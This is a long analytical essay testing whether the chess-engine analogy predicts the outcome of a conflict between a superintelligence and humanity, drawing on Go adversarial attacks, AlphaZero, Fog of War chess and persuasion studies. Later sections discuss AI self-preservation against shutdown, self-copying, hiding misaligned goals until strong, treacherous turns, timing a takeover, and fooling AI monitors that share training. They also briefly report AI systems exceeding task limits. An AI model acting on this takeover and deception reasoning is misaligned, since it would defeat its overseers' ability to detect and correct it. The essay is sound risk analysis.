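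A program can find these weaknesses even if it is less capable than its target. The Go attacker was a much smaller network than KataGo and played like a novice. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that trains no attacker and instead searches for situations in which an agent fails.

Realistic practice is the harder condition to meet. In Go, the attacker could lose many games without consequence, and every game ended with a clear score. Testers can check whether a copy of an AI falls for a trick in a simulation, but a war with humanity is hard to simulate, and a capable AI might recognise the test and behave differently. Once the AI was acting on its own, people could no longer try attacks on it safely, and it might have changed since they copied it. The original ring attack, for example, stopped working on KataGo after five months of light retraining.

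An AI that learns during the contest would be even harder to exploit. Pelrine could use the same trick 14 times because the bot never changed, and Tseng and colleagues suggest updating engines while they are under attack as a possible defence. If there is only one encounter, though, the AI cannot learn from losing it either. Pelrine prepared with records of other games and then beat a bot he had not trained against, so a flaw found in one system can be used against a related one. People might find a flaw in an AI's predecessor and use it against the AI, provided the AI still had the flaw and had not worked out that they knew about it.

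Proponents of the engine argument can reply that a superintelligence would be harder to fool. KataGo cannot work out why an opponent who plays like a beginner keeps building the same strange shape, but a system that could reason about its own weaknesses might. This is a real difference, but it's unclear how much protection it gives. Tseng and colleagues note that large language models also fail badly on inputs designed to make them fail, and they expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go. Attacks become harder on small boards, where engines play close to perfectly, and the ring and gift attacks worked only on boards of at least 11×11. A conflict with humanity would be far more complicated than Go on a full-sized board, so even a superintelligence might be far from playing it perfectly.

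### Exploitable humans

An AI could look for flaws in people as the odds bots do in chess. If it talked to millions of people, it could try slightly different wordings of a request and record which ones work. It would not have a frozen copy of anyone, but people's habits change slowly, and many institutions publish the procedures they follow. Most failed attempts would do it little harm, because a person who ignores an odd message seldom reports it.

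People, unlike KataGo, notice when something is wrong and warn each other. A fraud that works in its first month can be widely known by its sixth, and a bank can change its rules after a single large loss. An AI would therefore do best to test a trick quietly on a small scale and then use it widely before anyone could respond. That would be difficult if the trick only worked on heads of government, who are few and well guarded, and easier if it worked on ordinary employees.

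Institutions also protect themselves by requiring several people to approve important decisions. If a trick fools one official in ten, and three have to approve an order, it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, as long as the officials' mistakes are independent. If they all trained in the same way and rely on the same database, whatever fools one may fool all three, which would raise the chance to one in ten. The Go engines had this problem. Different teams built KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, but all four engines lost to the ring attack, probably because they learned in much the same way. A second engine checking KataGo's moves might well have approved the losing ones. Using one AI to supervise another would carry the same risk if the two had similar training.

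## Fixed rules and a limited set of moves

The rules of a board game give an engine a complete description of the contest, so it can practise as often as its programmers like. They also limit both players to legal moves. Pelrine beat KataGo within the rules of Go, and KataGo could not break them to avoid losing. A conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would have no such rules, so the argument from engines can't rely on either effect.

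### Practising the exact contest

The rules of chess and Go determine a complete list of legal moves in every position. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, so two moves by each side can go about 1.5 million ways in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Leela Chess Zero was modeled on, represents a chess move as one of 64 starting squares combined with one of 73 ways of moving, which makes 4,672 combinations. It sets the probability of every illegal combination to zero. The combinations cover only ways of moving a piece on the board, so they exclude actions such as bribing the opponent or adding a ninth pawn.

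The rules also determine exactly what position each move leads to, so they work as a perfect simulator. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero no chess strategy at all, only the rules. The program uses them to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to tell when a game is over and to score it. That is enough for it to learn by self-play:

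1. A neural network starts with random settings. For any position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations, each following one line of play from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has rarely tried.
3. It picks its move at random, with the chances in proportion to how often the simulations tried each one. Some added noise makes it explore moves that the network dislikes.
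4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules supply the result.
5. Training adjusts the network to make its estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the proportions from the simulations. The next games use the adjusted network.

The adjustment in the last step reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the set of proportions from the simulations and p is the network's own probabilities. The last term keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large. The method works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess does. The network learns to guess at once what previously took 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from that better guess.

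AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and it surpassed Stockfish after four hours. Someone who played ten games a day for sixty years would finish about 220,000 games, so AlphaZero played about 200 times as many.

AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in its first match against Stockfish. According to ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, critics complained about the time limit of one minute per move and Stockfish's small memory. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al.) then reported a match of 1,000 games with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 574.5–425.5 (McGourty, 2018, *AlphaZero really is that good*). By the rating formula, that is a gap of only about 52 points, because most of the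 games were draws. AlphaZero also won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

The same method worked for shogi, or Japanese chess, in which players can put the pieces they capture back almost anywhere on the board as their own. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, puts the number of possible positions at 10^71, compared with 10^47 for chess. After twelve hours of training, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion shogi program. Self-play can therefore handle pieces that change sides, as long as the rules specify exactly when and how this happens.

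DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The same learning method worked for both chess and shogi, but the network trained on chess would have been useless at shogi.

### Skill without a rehearsal

Nobody can write an exact simulator for a conflict between AI and humanity, because it would have to determine what each government does after a cyberattack, which soldiers obey an unusual order and how long a damaged factory takes to reopen. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* attributes AlphaZero's success partly to the small number of legal moves in chess and partly to the chance to "reset", or return to an earlier position and try something else. An agent learning from the real world has no such limit on its possible actions and can't return to an earlier state.

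They also argue that a learner gets exponentially less useful feedback as its plans get longer. Suppose each step of a plan has a 5% chance of ruining it. About 13% of attempts would survive 40 steps, but only one in 800 million would survive 400, so an AI that learned only from successful attempts would have almost nothing to learn from. Self-play avoids this problem because a mistake that loses the game for one side wins it for the other, so even a game full of blunders produces a useful result.

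A superintelligence would therefore need skill that transfers from tasks it could practise. Human commanders also rely on transferred skill, because they can't practise the next war before fighting it, and some commanders are still much better than others. Without a simulator, an AI would lack the large advantage AlphaZero gained from 44 million practice games, but it could still be the more able side.

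Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) to train models in programming and mathematics, so Barak and Edelman's claim that it has had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is out of date. Their examples of leading AI systems are GPT-3 and Dall-E. But a computer can usually check the answers in programming and mathematics. An AI can also practise breaking into a copy of a computer system thousands of times and find out at once whether it succeeded. It cannot practise keeping a coalition of human allies together for five years in the same way. Anyone judging its ability in a war would therefore have to infer it from how well the AI did at other things, and the inference would be safer for some parts of the war than for others.

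### Winning away from the board

Under the rules of chess, someone playing Stockfish may not unplug it, phone a grandmaster or consult a second engine, and Stockfish cannot invent a new piece or take control of an opponent's knight. *real is rich*, a short reference entry, lists some of the things people could do if a chess game were simply an event in a room: bribe the opponent with candy, drug or shoot them, move the pieces while they weren't looking, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat.

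Most moves outside the rules need no skill at chess. An amateur can move pieces behind someone's back about as well as Magnus Carlsen can, so a contest without rules between the two would be much more even than a chess game. The amateur would do even better against Stockfish, because he could close the program. Removing the rules helps whichever player is better at the newly allowed moves, and a chess engine cannot make any of them.

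A superintelligence, by definition, would be better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a noughts-and-crosses program could do more than draw if it could act outside the game. If it could use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, it might reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. Another entry, *rich domain*, calls a domain rich if it has too many strategies for people to find all the best ones and they don't know enough about it to firmly rule things out. The entry ranks noughts and crosses played in the real world as richer than Go confined to the board. Several times in 2025 and 2026, AI systems went beyond the limits of the tasks people had set them.

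Yudkowsky thinks an open world favours the more capable side, because that side can find options the other doesn't know exist. Barak and Edelman think the chess comparison leaves out humanity's main advantage, which is that people "can and will use all the tools at their disposal", including other AI systems. Both views are right about some of the restrictions chess imposes, and removing each restriction has a different effect.

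### Switching it off

Being able to unplug the opponent favours humanity as long as the AI runs on a few machines that people can find. It helps less once the AI has copied itself. Suppose people have a 95% chance of shutting down any one copy, independently of the others, and one remaining copy is enough for the AI to carry on. Their chance of shutting down every copy would be 60% with ten copies, 8% with fifty and 0.6% with a hundred.

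These numbers probably overstate how well the AI would do, because a large model needs expensive hardware and a lone survivor would have lost most of its computing power. People could also cut the power to whole data centres, if they were willing to lose everything else that ran there. They would be much less willing if hospitals and banks depended on the same machines.

A capable AI might also be able to turn off things that people need, such as a city's electricity, whereas Stockfish can only make chess moves. Causing a blackout would be a poor move while the AI still relied on the same power stations and repair crews, but a much better one once it had its own supply.

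### Consulting a second engine

Chess organisers ban players from consulting engines because doing so would greatly improve their results. titotal's expected score against Stockfish is about 1 in 1.3 million. If titotal copied the moves of an engine rated 200 points below Stockfish, that expected score would rise to 0.24.

Barak and Edelman base their argument on this kind of help. They accept that an AI might far outperform today's humans in many fields, but they say it would face people with powerful AI systems of their own. They distinguish "short-term" systems, which produce things people can judge on their merits, such as software or a bridge design, from "long-term" ones, which pursue strategies over years. In their view, humans would lose control only if long-term systems were much more powerful than people working with short-term ones. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms,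 one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the AI-run firm would have much of an advantage.

Barak and Edelman's main reason, which is close to Hoel's, is that human affairs are too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much with long plans. They support this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, roughly the top fifth, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to running a large organisation, its leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

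The Swedish figures are weak evidence about superintelligence because they show who gets the top jobs rather than who would do them best. Barak and Edelman reasonably reply that firms paying such high salaries are unlikely to keep overlooking better candidates, but firms have only ever had humans to choose from. The differences among Swedish executives are tiny compared with the gap assumed in the engine argument.

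The history of chess gives Barak and Edelman's case mixed support. They note that teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer add anything. But a team whose human adds nothing still plays as well as its engine. Humanity could therefore have a good chance with AI systems only slightly weaker than the hostile one, even if every human involved were hopelessly outclassed. If its systems were 800 rating points weaker, its expected score would fall back to about one point in a hundred.

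People would also have to trust advice they couldn't understand. Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser, which explains how each decision will improve something measurable, with an AI chief executive, whose strategy may have no short explanation. Stockfish is like the chief executive. It may recommend giving up a queen because of thousands of variations that no person could read through, and an amateur who rejected every move they didn't understand would lose most of its help. Barak and Edelman expect strategies without short explanations to be much less useful in the real world. If they are wrong, people who insisted on explanations would be at a serious disadvantage against an AI that didn't need them.

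They hope to close some of this gap by having people check what AI systems propose, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. This is true of a mathematical proof or a password, but less so of a queen sacrifice, because showing that the sacrifice works means finding an answer to every good reply. Plans for a conflict are more like the sacrifice, since an opponent will look for the reply that the planner missed.

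Barak and Edelman's proposal for computer security is more promising. They suggest that AI tools could greatly expand the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. This would restore fixed rules in an area that the AI could otherwise exploit, and would also protect against human criminals. But the proof would cover only the software. Like the noughts-and-crosses player with its radio, an AI that couldn't break the program might pay an employee to let it in.

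### Inventing a piece

Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner as an example of a move that the weaker side doesn't know is possible. The version in *Strong uncontainability* is set in the tenth century. Someone then who wanted a cooler house might think of moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner, or recognise its blueprint as a solution.

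The entry gives two reasons to expect surprises like this from a more capable mind. Some subjects, such as human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood, and past discoveries about them were often unexpected. People in earlier centuries also didn't know important laws of nature, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know them all. But people understand some subjects well enough to know limits on what any mind could do. In chemistry, for example, they can be confident that nobody, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. An AI would be more likely to find a new weapon in the parts of science that people understand least.

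An AI that designed a new weapon would still have to build it. A modern engineer who arrived in the eleventh century knowing exactly how an air conditioner works probably couldn't make one, because there would be no electricity, no refrigerant and nobody who could make a reliable compressor. Yudkowsky's example assumes that the people who receive the design can build it. The side with better knowledge then wins because the other side does the building, which could also happen if companies built whatever an AI designed for them.

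The example also leaves out the centuries of experiments, by a great many people, that produced the knowledge. No eleventh-century genius could have worked it all out by thinking alone. A superintelligence would start with everything humans have published, but it would probably need experiments of its own to get far beyond that. In a short conflict, the freedom to invent would mainly help humanity, because it would already have laboratories and factories. In a longer one, it would favour whichever side was better at research.

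A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one brilliant plan, so sceptics must show that no such plan exists. Sceptics don't have to show this, because even a brilliant plan can fail. If a plan has ten steps and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan works only 35% of the time. If the AI can try five unrelated plans of this kind, the chance that at least one works is 88%, provided that people learn nothing from the first failure and leave the AI free to try again.

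### Pieces that change sides

A piece that changes sides shifts the material balance by twice its value, since one player loses it and the other gains it. In titotal's queen-odds games, the human started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. If one of the human's rooks had changed sides, Stockfish would have led 35 to 34.

Most of humanity's resources depend on people who could be persuaded, paid or deceived into changing sides. An AI's helpers could also desert it, but defections on both sides would favour the side that began with less. Suppose humanity controls 99% of the resources and a random tenth of each side's share changes hands. The AI's share rises from 1% to 10.8%, even if the AI is no more persuasive than its opponents. Humanity would still have about eight times as much as the AI.

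Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence would help an AI much with manipulation, noting how hard it is to talk a dog out of its bone or a child out of a toy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion on adults. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, and paid them to prepare and to do well. The debaters and several AI models tried to change people's minds about British policy questions in text conversations. On a scale of 0 to 100, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more. Among people who were opposed at first, 48% ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

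Smaller studies of attitudes often don't show whether people would act on those attitudes, so the researchers also ran a test with real money. People who had talked to either an AI or a professional fundraiser could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7.

This counts against the comparison with dogs and toddlers, because adults, unlike dogs, can follow an argument, and the AI could supply more arguments. It also shows some transfer of skill, since these were general-purpose models working from written instructions. The skill did not have to transfer very far, though, because such models have had a lot of practice at conversation and the strategy in the instructions came from earlier persuasion experiments.

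The AI's advantage over the debaters depended on how much it could write and how fast it could reply. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received about eight hours of AI-assisted coaching. The rules of chess impose a similar limit, because a player who thinks a thousand times faster still gets one move per turn. A conflict would have no turns, so the faster side would have an advantage wherever people or machines could act on its decisions quickly.

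Even without the limit, the AI's effect was about one and a half times the debaters', a much smaller advantage than Stockfish has over an amateur. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, and they risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Getting an officer to hand over a weapon or an engineer to disable an alarm would be much harder. But an AI that could talk to millions of people might need to win over only a few of them, and someone who defects can do the damage long before having second thoughts.

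Humanity could use persuasive AI systems of its own, as Barak and Edelman would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides of a dispute have access to the best systems, power may pass to whoever builds and controls them, who can decide which positions the systems will argue for. In a conflict with an AI, the worry would be whether people really controlled the systems advising them. A second engine gives an amateur a chance against Stockfish only if it isn't also trying to make the amateur lose.

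## Perfect information and hidden intentions

An amateur who distrusts a second engine's advice can still look at the board. Every piece is visible, so Stockfish can't attack with a hidden one, and both sides know that a game is under way. Anyone forecasting the result can also count the pieces first. But people might not know that a conflict with an AI had begun, what the AI could do, or which computers, bank accounts and employees it controlled, so a forecaster might have to guess the starting position.

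### Chess with part of the board hidden

The cleanest way to test the effect of hidden information is to keep the game the same and hide part of the board. In Fog of War chess, both players start with the usual pieces, but each sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. A player who can't move a pawn forward knows that something is in the way but not what it is. Nobody announces check, and the game ends when one player captures the other's king.

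*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that did very well in the fog, even though a stronger player's calculations are less reliable when they start from a guess. Obscuro lists every position consistent with what it has seen, about 17,000 on average, and samples up to a few hundred of them. It looks ahead from these, using Stockfish 14 to score the positions it reaches. It then searches for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. The resulting strategy may include up to three moves, from which Obscuro picks at random.

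The randomness matters because an opponent who could predict Obscuro's every move would in effect be playing ordinary chess, while Obscuro was still in the fog. In a sample of 10,000 games, Obscuro opened with its queen's pawn 66% of the time and its c-pawn 30%. Even someone with a perfect copy of the program couldn't tell which it would play in a given game. Yudkowsky can't predict Stockfish's moves because Stockfish calculates better than he does, whereas a good player in the fog deliberately randomizes its moves so that its opponent can't predict them.

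In Zhang and Sandholm's tests at 3+2, the usual speed for this variant, Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against players rated between 1450 and 2006 on Chess.com. It then played 20 games over two days against the top-ranked player, rated 2318, who had a night to study the first ten. Running on an ordinary desktop computer, Obscuro won 16–4. By the rating formula, that score implies a gap of 241 points, but with so few games the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45 to 490.

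The best human still lost to Obscuro in the fog, but four wins in twenty is far better than the one point in a hundred that Carlsen could expect against Stockfish. Obscuro may be less far ahead of its human rivals than Stockfish is. But the fog also makes upsets more common, because strong play involves calculated risks that sometimes fail. One opening trap captures Obscuro's king on the third move if Obscuro happens not to guard against a queen it can't see. Any beginner who keeps trying the trap will eventually win a game, and Zhang and Sandholm think it likely that even perfect players would sometimes lose this way. Such losses are rare, though, and Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against an opponent that moved at random.

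Hidden information can also rescue a player who is behind. In one game against the top-ranked player, Obscuro was a piece down and losing. It sent its queen on a long route around the edge of the board towards the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. Its opponent could easily have stopped the attack or launched a counterattack, but didn't see the queen coming and lost. An AI that could hide its preparations might similarly overcome some of humanity's lead in resources.

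Programs have beaten the best humans at other games with hidden information. In Stratego, a war game, each side arranges 40 pieces in secret. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program trained for a few thousand dollars. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, who had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that did not adapt to him. Sokota and colleagues note that competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess, because strong play requires so much randomness. The margins were narrower in Generals.io, an online strategy game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that a program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

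Hidden information by itself therefore doesn't protect the weaker side. But in all these games, the players know what the possibilities are. A Stratego player knows that the enemy has a flag but not where it is. Ataraxos learned to guess the hidden pieces by playing against itself, with the right answers available for training. Neither side could prepare for a first conflict that way, and people might not even know what kinds of capabilities the AI had.

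### How long it takes to see who is better

Poker also involves luck, because the cards are dealt at random. In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top professionals over 20 days. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that it won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). A result this good would be very unlikely by luck alone (p = 0.0002).

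These figures imply that the typical swing from luck in a single hand was about 90 times Libratus's average gain. If its true advantage matched the measured one, it would have been ahead 54% of the time after 100 hands, 63% after 1,000 and 86% after 10,000. An average result would take about 33,000 hands to become statistically significant. The better player still wins in the long run, but a first conflict with an AI would be a single contest.

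### Not knowing that the game has begun

Players of all these games at least know they have an opponent. Someone who doesn't know this gives the other side free moves, like handicap stones in Go. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover* argues that people could lose the ability to prevent a takeover years before an AI visibly took control.

Some of its examples involve no secrecy. In one, simple AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down. In another, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously. In both cases, people can see most of what is happening and still fail to act in time.

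An AI that wanted to stay hidden would also have to choose its free moves carefully. It could earn money through what looked like ordinary business, but it would struggle to disguise a weapons factory. Secrecy would protect it from attack but limit how quickly it could catch up with humanity's resources.

### What early discovery depends on

titotal's case for humanity's chances depends on people discovering a rogue AI early, and defenders of the engine argument reply that it would stay hidden until it was sure of winning. titotal accepts that secret information favours the more intelligent side, and one reader of the post called detecting deceit "a battle of brains". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the AI's reason for hiding. If it revealed goals that its developers didn't want, they could modify it or shut it down, so it would do better to behave well until they no longer could.

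The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition of a "treacherous turn", quoted in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Carlsmith notes that the AI need not have been pretending. It might cooperate at first because that is the best way to get what it wants, and only consider attacking when an opportunity appears. People would find this harder to detect than a plot made in advance, because the AI would have no plan to attack until then.

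For titotal's forecast to be right, people would have to notice the AI in time, believe the evidence and be willing to shut down something valuable. The defenders' forecast requires the AI to stay hidden until it is strong enough. Intelligence would help it hide, but people can sometimes catch a cleverer opponent through routine checks. An accountant can catch a brilliant embezzler because the missing money has to come from somewhere, and an AI's computations use electricity and often leave logs.

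The time the AI needs also matters. An AI that needed five years would escape notice 30% of the time if people had a 2% chance of noticing it each month, and 89% of the time if they had a 0.2% chance.

Noticing that an AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, might not be enough to stop it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company learns that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. AI Futures Project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what might happen if the model fought back.

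### The cost of waiting

An AI that stays hidden still takes a risk by waiting. The essay *can the ai afford to wait* points out that further training might change the AI's goal, which the AI might consider as bad as defeat. Its developers might also apply new safety techniques to it or replace it with a better model. The AI might learn to protect its goal by manipulating its own training, but unless it learned this before it was strong enough to attempt a takeover, it would still be under pressure to act early. That pressure would be weaker if the AI expected training to change its goal only slightly.

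Rivals would also put pressure on a model not to wait. In the AI Futures Project scenario, two competing companies are only a month behind the leader. A model that waited a year might face several others of similar ability, with goals of their own.

According to the essay, the AI would weigh these risks against its improving chances of success. As an invented example, suppose an attempt today would have a 20% chance of success, rising by five percentage points a month to a maximum of 95%. Each month, the AI also has a fixed chance of losing its opportunity through discovery, retraining, replacement or a rival. The table shows the best time for it to act.

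| Monthly chance of losing the opportunity | Best month to act | Chance of success if it acts then | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 95% | 70% |
| 5% | 15 | 95% | 44% |
| 8% | 8 | 60% | 31% |
| 15% | 2 | 30% | 22% |

When the AI's monthly risk of losing its opportunity is low, it waits until it is almost sure to win, as the defenders expect. When the risk is high, it does better to act early, and most such attempts fail. A failed attempt would warn people, but it might also do great harm. Even at a risk of 5% a month, the AI would lose its opportunity before it was ready more than half the time. This would do little to protect people if its replacement had equally bad goals.

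The same risks affect whether the AI attacks at all. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that receives a reward r at each step while it remains under human control, with a probability p that people shut it down at that step. If the AI values each step γ times as much as the one before, the value of never confronting people is

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

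With γ = 0.99, V is 100r if the risk of shutdown, p, is zero and about 50r if p is 1%. If a successful takeover would be worth 100r and a failed one nothing, the AI would gain from any attempt with a better than even chance of success at p = 1%, and from one with a chance of just over 9% at p = 10%. More frequent shutdowns would therefore give an AI less time to prepare but make it willing to attempt a takeover at lower odds.

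An AI also has options besides attacking and waiting. A reader of *can the ai afford to wait* suggested that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably look for less risky ways to pursue its goals, including some that meant admitting its values differed from other people's. A second reader expected an AI with more than about a 5% chance of taking over to behave quite rationally, while a third thought some early systems would try to break out whether or not it made sense.

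These choices matter less if the AI is strong enough to win whenever it likes. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the trade-offs facing the AI become much more complicated.

### Forecasting without seeing the board

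Stockfish has to play from whatever position it is given. An AI that could choose when to start a conflict would mostly start ones it expected to win, so humanity's chances might be poor once a conflict had broken out, even if the AI was unlikely ever to start one. The confidence of the analogy's defenders that the AI would win would then come from its timing as well as its skill.

But the AI might also lack important information. It might not know whether people had noticed it, what backups they kept, or whether an apparent chance to escape was a test. If it acted when its chances looked best, it would tend to act when it was overestimating them.

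Secrecy also makes good behaviour less informative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI would have a 90% chance of getting through a year without arousing suspicion. If a harmless AI never arouses suspicion, a year without suspicion should lower that estimate only to about 18%. Because the estimate should still fall, it is a mistake to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of cunning.

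A forecaster who knew how capable both sides were would still need to know the starting position. titotal won 90% of games when Stockfish started without its queen and lost every game when it started without a knight. A forecaster who knew only that one of these pieces was missing, and thought each equally likely, should give Stockfish a 55% chance of winning.

Someone might give an AI a 95% chance of winning if it had already copied itself to computers around the world, but only 10% if it was still confined to one company's servers. An AI that is good at hiding is more likely to get out of those servers unnoticed, and the same skill makes it harder for anyone else to know which forecast applies.

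## A known goal and a clear winner

Stockfish's programmers built it to win, the rules of chess define a win, and whatever one player gains the other loses. In a conflict between AI and humanity, a forecaster who knew every computer the AI controlled would still need to know what it wanted to do with them. The AI might want something that doesn't require a fight, or it might prefer a deal to a victory.

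### Predicting without a known goal

If someone reversed the scores in Stockfish's search, it would pick the moves that left it worst off. It would calculate as well as ever, but it would give away its pieces and lose to almost anyone, the opposite of what its rating would predict. Yudkowsky's confidence that Kasparov would win likewise depended on knowing that Kasparov wanted to win.

Doubt about the engine's goal limits how confident the forecast can be. If there is a 10% chance that someone has set the engine to lose, its chance of winning can't be much above 90%. Making the engine stronger doesn't raise that limit, because a stronger engine would also lose more reliably if it were set to lose.

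Defenders of the engine argument don't know what a superintelligence's final goal would be, so they rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate aims serve most final goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates Bostrom's candidates for these aims, which include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Even an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and would have to stay switched on to do so. Similarly, chess players with very different plans nearly all want a safe king and control of the centre.

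*Institutional AI* also cites a mathematical result that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies tend to involve seeking power. For example, suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in a random order, its favourite will be one of the nine 90% of the time, so it will usually resist being switched off. But real goals aren't random, and this calculation ignores how hard each outcome would be to reach.

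Philosophers who have examined the claim closely mostly find some truth in it, but less than its defenders need. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even randomly chosen desires favour some kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve the agent's present desires. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take his work to show that some traditional versions of the argument may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the claim has an element of truth but may not predict much. Without knowing an AI's goal, it can be hard even to say which of two options gives it more power. An AI that wanted to prove theorems would get more from a data centre than from a harbour, but one that wanted to move cargo might not.

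*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Most people could do more of what they want with a stolen million pounds, but few rob banks. Defenders of the argument that AI will seek power must also show that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power. Cappelen and colleagues point out that states seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. But states also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, and a much stronger AI might have less to fear.

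### Grace's objections

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), who writes for the research project AI Impacts, thinks few goals would make a takeover worth the trouble. Her example is her own wish for some good romance. Taking over the universe would probably help if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that it makes no sense as a step towards romance or almost any other human goal. An AI would presumably find a takeover easier, but it would have to be so much easier that a laughable plan became the best one available. Grace also imagines superintelligent systems trying to raise Amazon's market share more or less legally. In her scenario, people end up buying far too much, but killing everyone never looks like a good way to sell more.

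She also doubts that a somewhat superhuman AI could take over with little effort. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. We should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match what a whole society can do.

This objection gets weaker as the AI gets stronger, so the first premise of the engine argument partly depends on the second. A wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to take over if it could do so with almost no risk or effort, but far fewer would if it faced a long war that it might lose. Someone who expects humanity to resist effectively therefore has less reason to expect an attack.

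Short-term goals also give an AI little reason to take over. As Grace says, a player who cares most about winning the timed game in front of them shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. People plan years ahead but rarely a century, so companies may see little value in training AIs to care about the distant future. She accepts that training might produce long-term goals by accident.

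A system can also push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. A thermostat keeps a room at 68°F, whereas a system that did everything possible to keep it there might rebuild the house, pay for research and establish a mining empire. Grace thinks customers may prefer a system between these two, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

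In one of her 2022 scenarios, most of the demand is for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. That looks less likely now that companies use AI agents for long tasks. But an agent that works on software for hours need not have any goals after the job is finished.

Even an AI with long-term goals might have acceptable ones. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile because leaving out one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a program trained on thousands of faces almost never does. She makes an exception for an AI that ends up with unrelated goals and pretends to share its makers'. The comparison with faces doesn't help much in that case, because an image generator has no goals that would lead it to draw good faces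 only while people are watching.

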